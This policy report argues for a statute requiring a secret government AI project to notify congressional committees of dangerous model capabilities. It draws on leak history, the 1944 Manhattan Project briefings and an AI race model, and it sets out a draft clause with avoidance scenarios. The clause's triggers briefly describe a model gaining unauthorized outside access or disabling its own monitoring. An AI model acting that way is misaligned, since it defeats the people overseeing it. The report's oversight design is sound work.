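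But Snider also found that investigators rarely identify leakers, so the agencies may have praised Congress without knowing who was behind many leaks. Each branch tends to blame the other. In a letter leaked in November 1985, CIA director William Casey accused the intelligence committees of leaking. The Senate Intelligence Committee replied that the news story in question came from material the committees did not have. *Durenberger Blames Reagan Administration for Some News Leaks* (Connell, 1986) reports that the committee's Republican chair said Casey himself had revealed that Russian pilots were flying reconnaissance aircraft in Nicaragua.

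A White House aide also blamed Congress when the Washington Post reported a covert plan to oust Manuel Noriega, Panama's leader. According to Time, the Senate committee's leaders from both parties said reporters had asked them about the plan before the committee's briefing. The Post's editors said they had sources in both Congress and the executive branch.

Congress and the executive branch have both leaked. In the 1970s, a House inquiry into the spy agencies never formally issued its report because the report leaked first. According to the Los Angeles Times, NBC obtained a draft report on the Iran arms sales that a Senate committee had voted 7 to 6 not to release. A watchdog report obtained by The Intercept (2025) found that senior Justice Department officials had approved leaks to two newspapers days before the 2020 election.

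No count of leaks is complete enough to settle how great a security risk notice poses. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Federal Cases Involving Unauthorized Disclosures to the News Media* (2019) is meant to list every federal leak case since 1778, but it covers only leaks that led to a formal investigation, a prosecution or an attempt to compel disclosure. A database described in the Project On Government Oversight's *CIA Drove Spike in Media Leak Investigation Requests Under Trump* covers leaks that agencies referred to the Justice Department, so it omits those the agencies chose not to pursue. Sagar (2013), discussing work by the law professor David Pozen, notes that leakers are almost never indicted. Courts have therefore established the source of very few leaks.

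*US Leak-Plugging Effort Turns Inward* reports that between 125,000 and 185,000 people could see highly sensitive intelligence in the 1980s. The 90 or so legislators and staff in DeWine's complaint were less than 0.1% of that number. By a rough estimate, they would have caused only about 7% of leaks even if each had been 100 times as likely to leak as anyone else with access.

The proportion would be higher for a small project. If 500 people already knew of the March result and notifying Congress added 40, the group would grow by 8%. The risk of a leak might grow by more than that, because legislators talk to reporters every day and engineers on a secret project do not.

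A duty to notify might also prevent some leaks. One congressional staffer told Snider that members were less likely to leak when they had access to intelligence and had agreed with the agencies on what they could say publicly. In the late 1990s, members of the Senate Intelligence Committee backed a bill partly to give executive-branch staff an authorized outlet for very sensitive information. An engineer has less reason to go to a newspaper with a worrying result if they can report it to a committee.

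### What a rival would learn

If the March result leaked, a rival would learn that a model can break into well-defended networks on its own. The rival could then fund work on the same ability with less fear of wasting its money. The value of the leak would depend on what was already public. A leak in March 2026 would have given the rival about six months' warning, because OpenAI announced in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's Critical level in cybersecurity. A leak after that announcement would have added little.

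A rival that saw a notice might learn for the first time that the project existed, though it wouldn't have the model's weights or know how the staff had trained it. A government could find a secret state program more threatening than a company's model with the same ability, because it would have to guess what the program was for.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some support for the claim that the rival would then cut corners. People played a simplified race in which unsafe development was faster, and those who were behind chose it more often. Players also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. Governments may not behave like players in a game. They also have spies, so a rival might have known it was behind without the leak.

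### The race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, give a mathematical reason to think that information can make a race more dangerous. In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score wins:

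score = c − s

A weaker team can win by taking fewer precautions. When µ is high, skill matters more than risk-taking. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. If *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the teams reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own level of safety.

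Suppose there are two teams, with *e* = 1 and µ = 2. One has a capability of 1.5 and the other 1.2. The stronger team always wins, but its level of safety depends on what the teams know:

- If neither team knows any capability, even its own, each sets *s* at µ / (e × n) = 2 / 2 = 1. There is no risk of disaster.
- If each team knows only its own capability, the winner sets *s* at c / (en − e + 1) = 1.5 / 2 = 0.75. The risk is 25%.
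- If both capabilities are public, the winner sets *s* at its lead divided by *e*, or 0.3 / 1 = 0.3. The risk is 70%.

The risk is highest in the last case because the race is close and both teams know it. The weaker team would drop all its precautions to win, giving it a score of 1.2, so the leader can't raise its safety level above 0.3 without losing. If the leader were ahead by 1 or more, it could be completely safe. Public information is therefore dangerous when the race is close, though it can reassure a leader that is far ahead.

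The model's formulas also give the average risk over all possible capabilities:

| Teams and conditions | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is the safest condition in every row, but information matters much less with five teams because the race is already dangerous. In the last row, sharing everything is safer than having each team know only its own capability.

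Notice to a domestic legislature doesn't fit any of the columns. In the model, the only parties who gain information are competitors, and a legislative committee isn't building an AI system. If the notice stayed secret, a rival would learn nothing new. A leak would also fit poorly, because the rival would learn the project's capability but the project wouldn't learn the rival's, and the model doesn't cover one-sided knowledge.

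The model also leaves out what governments can do about a race. In an online discussion titled *AI arms race*, a reader suggested to one of the model's authors that they add a government regulator. Legislators could require a minimum level of safety or support talks that reduce enmity. In the model, less enmity always lowers the risk. Armstrong and colleagues warn in a footnote that secrecy can interfere with building trust.

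Later work doesn't consistently favor secrecy. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the model but considers only the case in which every team knows everything, so it can't compare secrecy with openness. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. Hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace. This newer model seems closer to the position of two governments that might agree to slow down, since each would want to know whether the other was keeping its word.

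### The 1944 briefings

The Manhattan Project shows what a government can gain and lose by telling very few legislators about a secret program. President Roosevelt approved full-scale plants for the atomic bomb on December 28, 1942, according to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Officials at first paid for the work with money Congress had provided for other purposes, including funds for the Army Corps of Engineers.

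By 1944 the officials running the Manhattan Project wanted to move faster and needed more money. In Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, the New York Times reporter Catie Edmondson explains that they told only seven or eight legislators, including House Speaker Sam Rayburn and Senator Elmer Thomas. Secretary of War Henry Stimson asked these legislators to hide the money and discourage questions. Congress then approved $800 million under the heading "expediting production", and Edmondson found no real debate about it in the record.

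Even this small group nearly let the secret become public. Rayburn saw one of the legislators talking to a reporter, who had apparently just heard the secret. Rayburn appealed to the reporter's patriotism, and the reporter didn't publish it. Wartime censorship probably helped. But the most damaging leaks came from inside the project, where the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave details of the bomb to the Soviet Union.

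Secrecy allowed the project to get funding without a public debate, but it left Congress unable to check how the executive spent the money. In a February 1945 memorandum, Robert Patterson (1945), the under secretary of war, described asking a House subcommittee for more money. He told its members that the project had cost $1.2 billion so far, then declined to answer several other questions, and they raised no objection.

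Other legislators were less patient. The War Department refused to let Senator Harry Truman's committee on wartime waste visit the site at Pasco, Washington, and Stimson persuaded him to drop his inquiry, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*. Representative Albert Engel, who sat on the subcommittee that funded the army, threatened to demand an investigation. Patterson proposed showing him the project's spending on land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy Engel "for the time being". He also proposed that congressional leaders choose four discreet legislators to make a visit.

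Secrecy can also feed a race by letting each side exaggerate the other's progress. American officials feared in 1944 that Germany might be ahead in building an atomic bomb, but it never came close. Telling more legislators wouldn't by itself have corrected the mistake, since they knew no more about Germany than the officials did, but a committee with expert staff could have asked what evidence supported the fear. The senator whom officials told not to mention the meeting even to his staff had little chance to ask. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that racing also encourages secrecy, which makes it harder to debate the risks.

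### Would legislators demand more speed?

The 1944 briefings partly support the fear that legislators would press for faster work, because the legislators who knew about the bomb helped fund it and tried to prevent questions. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, later claimed that congressmen who visited the Tennessee plant were so impressed that they asked whether he needed more money. Edmondson treats Groves's stories with caution. But the executive had decided to speed up before it went to Congress.

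Legislators have also restrained secret programs. The Senate Intelligence Committee reported that the executive changed some covert programs in 1985 and 1986 in response to the committee's views. It also believed that if it had been briefed on the Iran arms sales, it might have persuaded President Reagan to cancel or change them, because the briefing would have revealed that his secretaries of state and defense opposed them. The committee was judging its own hypothetical influence, so this claim deserves some skepticism.

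The way officials present a result may affect how legislators react. Some policymakers interviewed for the CIA study complained that alarming briefings had provoked Congress into unnecessary legislation. One legislator, however, said that access to intelligence had helped congressional leaders "stop the panic and craziness up here". A notice about the March checkpoint should therefore describe the safeguards around it as well as what it can do.

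*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing leaves less time and labor for safety research. Congress could pay for more of that research, or push for talks with the rival, but only if it knew there was a problem. It could also respond to the notice by doubling the project's budget.

### An incentive not to look

A duty to report dangerous abilities gives an agency a reason not to look for them. The race model might seem to support not looking, because its teams are safest when they don't know their own capabilities. Mandatory testing would move a project from the table's first column toward the second, raising the risk from 0% to 33% in the two-team race with *e* = 1 and µ = 2.

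This conclusion depends on the assumption that a team can choose how safe to be without knowing what it has built. Staff who never test a checkpoint for hacking ability may not know that they need to isolate it. *Against racing to AGI* relies on a different model, by Joe Carlsmith, in which developers must evaluate a system's risks to know when to hold back. On that view, testing is part of safety, and an agency that avoids it takes a larger risk even if rivals learn nothing.

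The director would have an incentive to avoid testing even without a duty to notify, since a bad result might force a delay to the project. A duty to notify strengthens that incentive, but less than a licensing rule would, because the director could continue the project after sending the notice.

### Protecting the notice

Congress could reduce the risk of a leak by having officials brief legislators orally, so that no document could reach a reporter. But oral briefings can lose important detail. In October 1993, according to the CIA study, an analyst briefed senators on an intelligence estimate about Haiti and had to repeat his summary each time another senator arrived. Someone who was there said that by the end "all nuance had disappeared". In a similar briefing on the March result, an official might start by describing the test network's weaknesses and end up saying only that "the model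 can hack anything". Oral briefings also make it hard to establish later what officials said. Edmondson had trouble reconstructing the 1944 meetings because the legislators had kept them out of documents from the time.

Leaving out the technical method would do less harm. Legislators don't need to know which software flaws the checkpoint used to understand that it broke in, and a rival could do little with a notice that omitted them. But officials can leave out too much. In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the U.S. government's 1945 account of the bomb project, Smyth notes that the project's written records often omitted plutonium and even the bomb itself for security reasons. Patterson's figures on land and roads might have been accurate, but Engel could have learned nothing from them about the project's purpose. A statute should therefore let officials omit the method, but not the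 ability or the conditions of the test.

A secure reading room would keep the document out of legislators' offices while preserving a written record. The room could log each visitor, much as the intelligence committees had to record when they shared intelligence with other members, according to the CIA study. But few people may come. One staffer told Snider that he could not in good conscience recommend that his member spend time reading intelligence reports. After a 1996 bombing killed 19 American airmen in Saudi Arabia, the Senate committee's chair criticized the secretary of defense for not acting on warnings, though the committee had received the same warnings and done nothing. A reading room would work better if a clerk told each member when a new notice arrived and if committee staff had to read it within a few days.

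Security rules also differ between the two chambers and among congressional offices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026). An AI statute could set one standard for every committee that receives the notices, so that a rival couldn't simply target the office with the weakest security.

Finally, Congress could allow a short delay if the director gave written reasons. For example, the checkpoint might have found a flaw in widely used software, and a leaked notice could help criminals exploit it before the manufacturer fixed it. Omitting the flaw from the notice would usually solve this problem, so delays should be rare. A single delay of seven days would matter little to legislators at recent rates of AI progress.

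A promise to give reasons isn't enough, however. On June 17, 1986, Casey agreed with the Senate Intelligence Committee that the executive would explain its reasons whenever it notified only congressional leaders of a covert action. He was already withholding the Iran finding and kept withholding it. An AI statute could prevent this by requiring the director to give the completed notice and the reasons for delay to an inspector, who would deliver both to the committees on the eighth day.

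## A draft clause tested against avoidance

An agency that can delay a notice by only a week may still look for a way to avoid having to send one. The clause below shows how a statute could make that harder for the example project. It is this report's own draft, not law or a pending bill, and a real bill would need longer definitions.

### The clause

> (a) Covered program. A "covered program" is any activity, under any name, in which a federal agency trains an artificial intelligence model, pays for or directs its training, or obtains a version that the developer does not offer to other customers. Activities are one program if they share model weights or a training budget, or if an agency plans to combine them. Grouping activities does not postpone any notice. A "covered model" is any version of a model in the program that (1) took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, counting the training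 of every model from which it derives, or (2) gives anyone working on the program reason to believe that it has a listed ability. The "responsible official" is the person in charge of the program at each participating agency.

This definition depends on what an agency does, regardless of the program's title or who owns the weights. In the example project, the director is the responsible official. The compute limit matches the EU's and mainly determines which models staff must test. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) likewise treats reporting and closer scrutiny as the main functions of such limits.

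> (b) Events. The responsible official shall notify Congress when (1) a covered model shows a listed ability in any test, with any tools; (2) a covered model completes a listed test in half the time the baseline model needed, and again at each further halving; (3) anyone first uses a covered model for a purpose other than testing it on the program's own computers; or (4) any of these events occurs, or luck or a single remaining safeguard prevents it: (A) a model in the program gains unauthorized access to an outside system; (B) such a model disables its monitoring outside a test designed to provoke this; (C) such a model causes death, serious injury or major property damage; or (D) someone steals such a model's weights. The listed abilities are breaking into a specified test network without human help, giving substantial help with a weapon of mass destruction, and carrying out a training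 experiment without a person's approval of each step. The baseline model is the earliest version in the program's possession that can complete the test. The program shall keep every version it holds when this section takes effect until it has identified the baseline model, and shall then keep that model.

Any of these events requires a notice. The March checkpoint would trigger a notice by breaking into the test network, and later checkpoints would trigger more as they got faster. Experts consulted for *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) warned that small increases in ability can add up, so the comparison uses a fixed baseline.

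> (c) Testing. The program shall test its newest covered model for every listed ability at least every 60 days, and shall test any covered model before a use that requires notice. The inspector general may repeat any test. If the program misses a test, the responsible official shall give notice as if the model had the ability, and shall state that nobody has tested it.

If the project passed the compute limit in January, the director would have to test for hacking by March. A late test would trigger a notice to legislators, just as a successful break-in would.

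> (d) Clock. The responsible official shall give written notice within three days of an event in (b)(4) and within seven days of any other event or missed test. The period starts when any employee or contractor has reasonable cause to believe that the event has occurred, whether or not any official has made a determination.

The engineer's repeat test on March 9 would make the notice due on March 16, even if the project's review board had not met.

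> (e) Recipients. The notice shall go to every member of the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, and the Committee on Appropriations of each chamber, whichever agency runs the program. The chair and ranking member of each committee, and their cleared staff, shall also receive the test records. Other members may read the records after 30 days unless the chair and ranking member both extend the restriction.

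All members of the committees quickly learn that something has happened, but fewer people see the details at first. The list of committees stays the same if the Pentagon takes over the project. The Armed Services committees would probably object to being left out, so a real bill might add them.

> (f) Content. The notice shall state what happened and when, the conditions of any test, who is using the model, what safeguards apply to it, and what the official does not yet know. It may omit technical methods. The official shall send a full report on any event in (b)(4) within 60 days.

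The director could leave out which software flaws the checkpoint exploited, but not the fact that it broke in.

> (g) Delay. The responsible official may delay a notice once, for seven days, by giving the inspector general the completed notice and written reasons before the deadline. The inspector general shall deliver both to the committees on the eighth day.

The director can't use the extra week to decide whether to tell Congress, because the notice is already in someone else's hands.

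> (h) Changes. A panel of scientists who do no work for the program may change the compute limit, the listed abilities and the tests. No change takes effect until the committees receive the new wording and the reasons for it. A change that could reduce the number of notices also may not take effect until 60 days after the committees receive results for the same model under both the old and new rules, and it shall expire after two years.

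The panel can tighten the rules in a day, but can relax them only slowly and for a limited time.

> (i) Statements and lapse. Every 90 days, for each program that has used more than 10²⁴ operations, the responsible official shall sign a statement that lists every notice, every covered model, and the largest model that is not covered, with the operations used and the best test results. The official shall certify that no other event has occurred, or explain why certification is impossible, and shall attach a signed answer from the head of each laboratory. Once 100 days have passed without a statement, or while a notice is overdue, the program may not train a covered model, or use one except for testing. The program may still pay for security. Any employee or contractor may tell the inspector general or the committees about a missing notice.

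A signed statement that nothing reportable has happened is called a negative certification. Since 2010, the U.S. Congress has required something similar from the heads of intelligence agencies, who must certify every year that, to the best of their knowledge, their agency has complied with the intelligence oversight laws and submitted everything due. An official who can't certify this must explain why, describe what is missing and promise to send it as soon as possible. This gives an honest official an alternative to signing a false statement. The draft clause requires certification more often than once a year and adds the laboratory heads' answers.

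The lapse also has a rough precedent. In 2002, Congress gave the director of central intelligence 180 days to deliver certain overdue reports or lose a third of the money for running his office. The draft halts training instead, because the director of a well-funded project might tolerate a smaller office budget.

### Renaming, splitting or moving the program

If the director renamed the project a "computing support service", the draft would still apply because it covers "any activity, under any name". The U.S. Code has a similar catch-all for sensitive programs, but it excludes whole departments that other laws cover, while the draft excludes none. The drawback is that the draft also covers some harmless work. A very large weather model, for example, would have to undergo hacking tests even though it would obviously fail them.

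A project that officials never admit to could still escape notification. The committees wouldn't notice a missing statement because they wouldn't be expecting one. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) points out that agencies mostly control the records on which congressional oversight depends. The committees would therefore probably learn of such a project only from an employee willing to come forward or an unexplained budget item.

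The director could also split the project among three offices, each using 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train part of one model. Each office would be below the limit, but the total would be 1.2 × 10²⁵. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) notes that the EU's AI Act counts the "cumulative" computation used to train a model. The draft extends that idea to offices that share weights or money, or that an agency plans to combine.

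Grouping could become an excuse for delay, as it did in Charles Cooper's opinion on the Iran arms sales, so the draft states that grouping does not postpone any notice. Grouping also burdens genuine collaborations, since two laboratories with a joint training budget would have to add up their computing records even if their models were unrelated.

If only the director knew that the three offices' work would be combined, the offices' staff would have no reason to add up the totals, but spending records might reveal the connection. The House Intelligence Committee has approved a bill that would bar intelligence agencies from concealing financial information from the intelligence committees, according to ExecutiveGov's *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT*. Congress could apply the same ban to every agency with a covered program.

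Moving the project to a contractor would not let the director avoid giving notice, because the department would still pay for the training. If the National Security Agency took over the project while the department kept funding it, the official in charge at each agency would have to give notice. The committees might then receive two accounts of the same event, which would waste some time but could expose disagreements. U.S. intelligence law already provides for yearly notice of memoranda of understanding, and a committee could learn from those agreements where a project had gone.

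A company could still train a model with its own money, hoping to sell it to the government later. The agency would not have to notify legislators until it obtained the model. An ally could also train a model and share only its output, such as a list of software flaws. Extending the clause to every useful result from a foreign AI system would cover much ordinary intelligence sharing, so the draft leaves this gap open.

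### Skipping the test or stopping just short

Suppose the director thinks the next checkpoint has a 40% chance of breaking into the test network. Without a testing duty, skipping the test cuts the chance of having to send a notice based on that test from 40% to zero. Under the draft, skipping it raises the chance of having to send a notice to 100%, so a director who wants to avoid sending one does better to run the test.

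This presumption rests on a missing test, whereas the one in the AI Act rests on training compute, and existing notice laws offer no obvious precedent for it. It is easier to justify here than in a rule that punishes companies, because the immediate result is only a notice. But committees will sometimes receive an alarming notice because a test network was under repair. The notice must state that nobody has tested the model, which should stop committees from mistaking it for a report of a real break-in.

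The director could comply by running a bad test, with poor tools or too little time. The draft counts the best result under any setup and lets the inspector general repeat the test, but neither rule helps if nobody knows how to bring out the ability. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that benchmarks often fail to capture important AI capabilities, and recommends protecting whistleblowers as well as requiring reports. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* describes another remedy, in which the government places auditors inside each frontier AI company to oversee the tests. Congress could likewise put independent auditors inside a government project, though it would need people with both the skill and the clearances.

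A director who expects a threshold to cause trouble may stop just below it, as the manager of the AH-1Z helicopter program did by cutting an order to avoid a cost breach. If the project stopped training at 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations, its model would fall below the compute threshold. The clause would still cover the model if anyone on the staff had reason to believe it had a listed ability, and the quarterly statement would show how close the model had come to the compute threshold.

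*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends setting the threshold at which staff must report a capability well below the level at which the risk becomes unacceptable. With this buffer, a model that stops just short of the threshold should still be tolerably safe. The buffer also means Congress would have to accept many notices about models that turn out not to matter.

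Some of this avoidance would be welcome. If the director kept the model small to avoid writing to Congress, the country would have a less powerful secret model. Avoidance would be harmful if hundreds of people used a model that stayed under the limit and that nobody suspected. The draft would not require immediate notice of that model, and the committees might see only a line about it in a quarterly statement.

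### Changing the test or the label

If the checkpoint kept breaking into the test network, the director might propose a better-defended network. U.S. law requires notice of new criteria for special access programs only after the change. Congress set a stricter rule for sensitive military operations, requiring the secretary of defense to give 14 days' notice before changing the procedures for reporting them.

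The draft's 60-day wait gives the committees more time, and it requires results for the same model under both tests. If the March checkpoint broke into the old network but not the new one, the committees would learn of a kind of result that they would no longer hear about once the old test was dropped. However, staff must keep running an outdated test for two months, even if it contains an obvious mistake. They could add a corrected test immediately, but would have to report the results of both.

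Small adjustments are harder to control. If engineers installed a routine security update on the test network every week, the network could be much harder to break into after a year, even though nobody had formally changed the test. Keeping a sealed copy of the original network would let an inspector measure the difference.

Calling the checkpoint a research prototype would not exempt it, since the draft contains no exclusion for prototypes. The Pentagon's broad reading of "traditional military activities" shows how far officials can stretch an exclusion. The compute limit already excludes most small experiments, but it would still cover some large failed ones, so staff would have to test models they were about to discard.

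A director could try to avoid the clause by assigning all 300 people on the project to the "testing team", so that nobody outside the team ever used the checkpoint. The draft therefore refers to the purpose of the use rather than the person's job. An engineer who used the checkpoint to write software for the next model would be using it for something other than testing. The director might reply that this was a test of its programming ability, and some such cases would be hard to judge. Using the checkpoint to break into a foreign ministry would not be hard to judge, because it would involve computers outside the program.

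### Withholding a determination

*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) proposes a duty to tell legislators about autonomous cyber operations. The paper acknowledges that the government could avoid giving notice by never finding that an operation meets the conditions. It concludes that better review of the notices can't solve this, because there would be no notice to review, and that the duty should instead arise when officials authorize the operation.

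That solution works for decisions, and the draft uses a version of it by requiring notice when someone first uses a covered model for a purpose other than testing. Nobody authorizes a test result, so for results the draft relies on the starting point in subsection (d). The deadline would not move even if the review board postponed its meeting until summer.

This makes a relatively junior person's knowledge legally important. A nervous contractor might report every odd result, and the director would have to send some notices that later proved wrong. Lawyers could also dispute whether one successful break-in in 50 attempts gave the engineer reasonable cause. The draft reduces that problem for listed tests because it requires a covered model to show the ability only once.

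Staff might respond by keeping fewer records. If the engineer told the director the result in person and deleted the log, an inspector would find little to examine. Malik and colleagues suggest giving legislators the power to interview the people who carried out the internal review, in closed session. They reason that several people would find it harder to keep a false story consistent under questioning than to write a false summary. They know of no direct test of this idea in secret oversight, but the quarterly statement would at least give a committee names to start with, since the head of every laboratory must sign an answer.

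### Who may change a threshold

Congress could write the compute limit and the tests into the statute, so that only Congress could change them. Legislators would then know what they had voted for. An agency could not persuade a friendly panel to raise a limit just before its model reached it, and an inspector would always know which rule applied. A fixed limit would also be easier to defend in a dispute with the agency, because Congress would have written it rather than a group of scientists.

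One reason to update thresholds is that the first numbers are likely to be wrong. In comments on a draft California report about frontier models, LawAI argues that a threshold can cover too many models while missing others. It also warns that legislators are likely to leave out a way to update thresholds unless someone presses for it.

Congress can amend a statute, but it often takes years. It revised the definition of a sensitive military operation in August 2018 and again in December 2021, about 40 months later. The compute needed to reach a given level of AI performance halved about every eight months in the estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. Over 40 months that means five halvings, so a program could match an older model with about 1/32 of the compute:

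(1/2)^(40/8) = (1/2)⁵ = 1/32

Several legislatures, including the EU's in the AI Act, have chosen to allow thresholds to be updated. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have had a state agency update its threshold from 2027. *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks*, a proposal, also treats its limit of 10²⁶ operations as a figure to re-evaluate.

An expiry date for the whole law would be another way to force a review. The Cato Institute describes a draft federal AI bill in which most major provisions end after three years, and worries that the government would build a large system only to dismantle it. The danger is greater for a notification duty, because few people notice when a secret report stops arriving. The Pentagon's annual reports on special access programs lost their legal basis in much this way in 2021.

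The draft lets an expert panel change the thresholds because a fixed number will almost certainly go out of date. The panel might make bad decisions, so any relaxation expires after two years and the earlier rule returns unless the panel repeats the whole process. The committees are also told of every change before it takes effect. By contrast, Representative Harrigan's proposed amendment would let the Pentagon change its AGI tiers without notice, according to the text filed with the U.S. House.

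The panel's membership is the weakest part of this arrangement. The panel's decisions would have legal force, so the Constitution probably requires the president, a department head or a court to appoint its members. A president could choose people who would relax every test. Fixed terms and a ban on working for the program would help only somewhat.

The committees could not veto a bad change on their own either, because the Supreme Court ruled out such vetoes in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). They would have 60 days to question the panel, publicize what they lawfully could or start work on a bill. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* observes that better oversight tools can't make legislators use them if they don't want to oversee an agency, and this is also true of a 60-day warning.

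### Comparison with published proposals

Most published bills on frontier AI regulate companies. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, under which the largest developers would report critical incidents to federal regulators or face penalties of up to $1 million a day. The Center for AI Policy's 2025 model bill exempts developers who spend less than $1 billion on training. A government project that spent $2 million a day would take 500 days to reach that figure.

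Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal concerns a program much like the example project, in which the U.S. government builds AGI itself. She recommends that technical staff report at regular intervals, when a model shows a listed ability, and whenever "effective compute" grows by a set factor. Effective compute is the number of operations adjusted for better algorithms, so a trigger based on it would be harder to avoid than the draft's limit, but staff would have to estimate effective compute. She cites company policies that required new tests each time effective compute doubled (OpenAI), quadrupled (Anthropic) or grew sixfold (Google DeepMind). If a project's effective compute grew a hundredfold, those rules would require six, three and two rounds of tests, respectively.

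Her reports would go to the project's board, certain executive branch officials, and the internal audit and risk teams, but would not have to go to legislators. She wants Congress to give the board legal power over major decisions, which is a stronger check than notifying legislators if the board is independent and a weaker one if it isn't. The two proposals could work together, since the draft needs information to move quickly from engineers to the director. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying a government system for urgent intelligence messages, which in its first year cut the time they took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. That speed would leave nearly all of the draft's three-day period for incidents for checking facts.

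Malik and colleagues' proposal is closer to the draft in form. A legislative oversight committee would receive notice within 72 hours after officials authorized an offensive cyber system that can act without human approval of each attack and might affect civilian infrastructure. The notice would confirm that officials had reviewed the operation and weighed its likely harm, and would list the targets and foreseeable side effects. The committee could then publish a redacted summary, which the draft does not provide for.

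Under that proposal, the March test would not require notice, because nobody had authorized an attack. Legislators would learn of the checkpoint only if an agency decided to use it against a foreign network in a way that might harm civilian infrastructure. The draft would require notice in March. But it allows seven days to report a new use, so the 72-hour rule would bring notice sooner once an operation was approved. Congress could adopt the shorter period for offensive uses.

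Malik and colleagues also examined whether oversight bodies in six democracies could lawfully receive the notice they propose. They found that at most one could, the American intelligence committees, and only for operations under the intelligence laws. Australia's committee may not review particular operations, and Britain's generally may not consider ongoing ones. French law also withholds the instructions that authorities give about ongoing operations. The researchers classified the laws themselves. Three separate runs of a language model also found that only one of the six could receive the notice, but the researchers acknowledge that this does not replace a second human reviewer.

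A British or Australian version of the draft might meet less resistance at first, since training a model is not clearly an operation. Difficulties would begin once an intelligence agency used the checkpoint. Malik and colleagues see a solution in Canadian law, which lets a minister keep an ongoing activity from the national security committee if a review would be harmful. The minister must give reasons, and the restriction ends when the activity does. Malik and colleagues would add a requirement for immediate notice, so a minister could postpone the committee's questions about the checkpoint but not hide the decision to use it.
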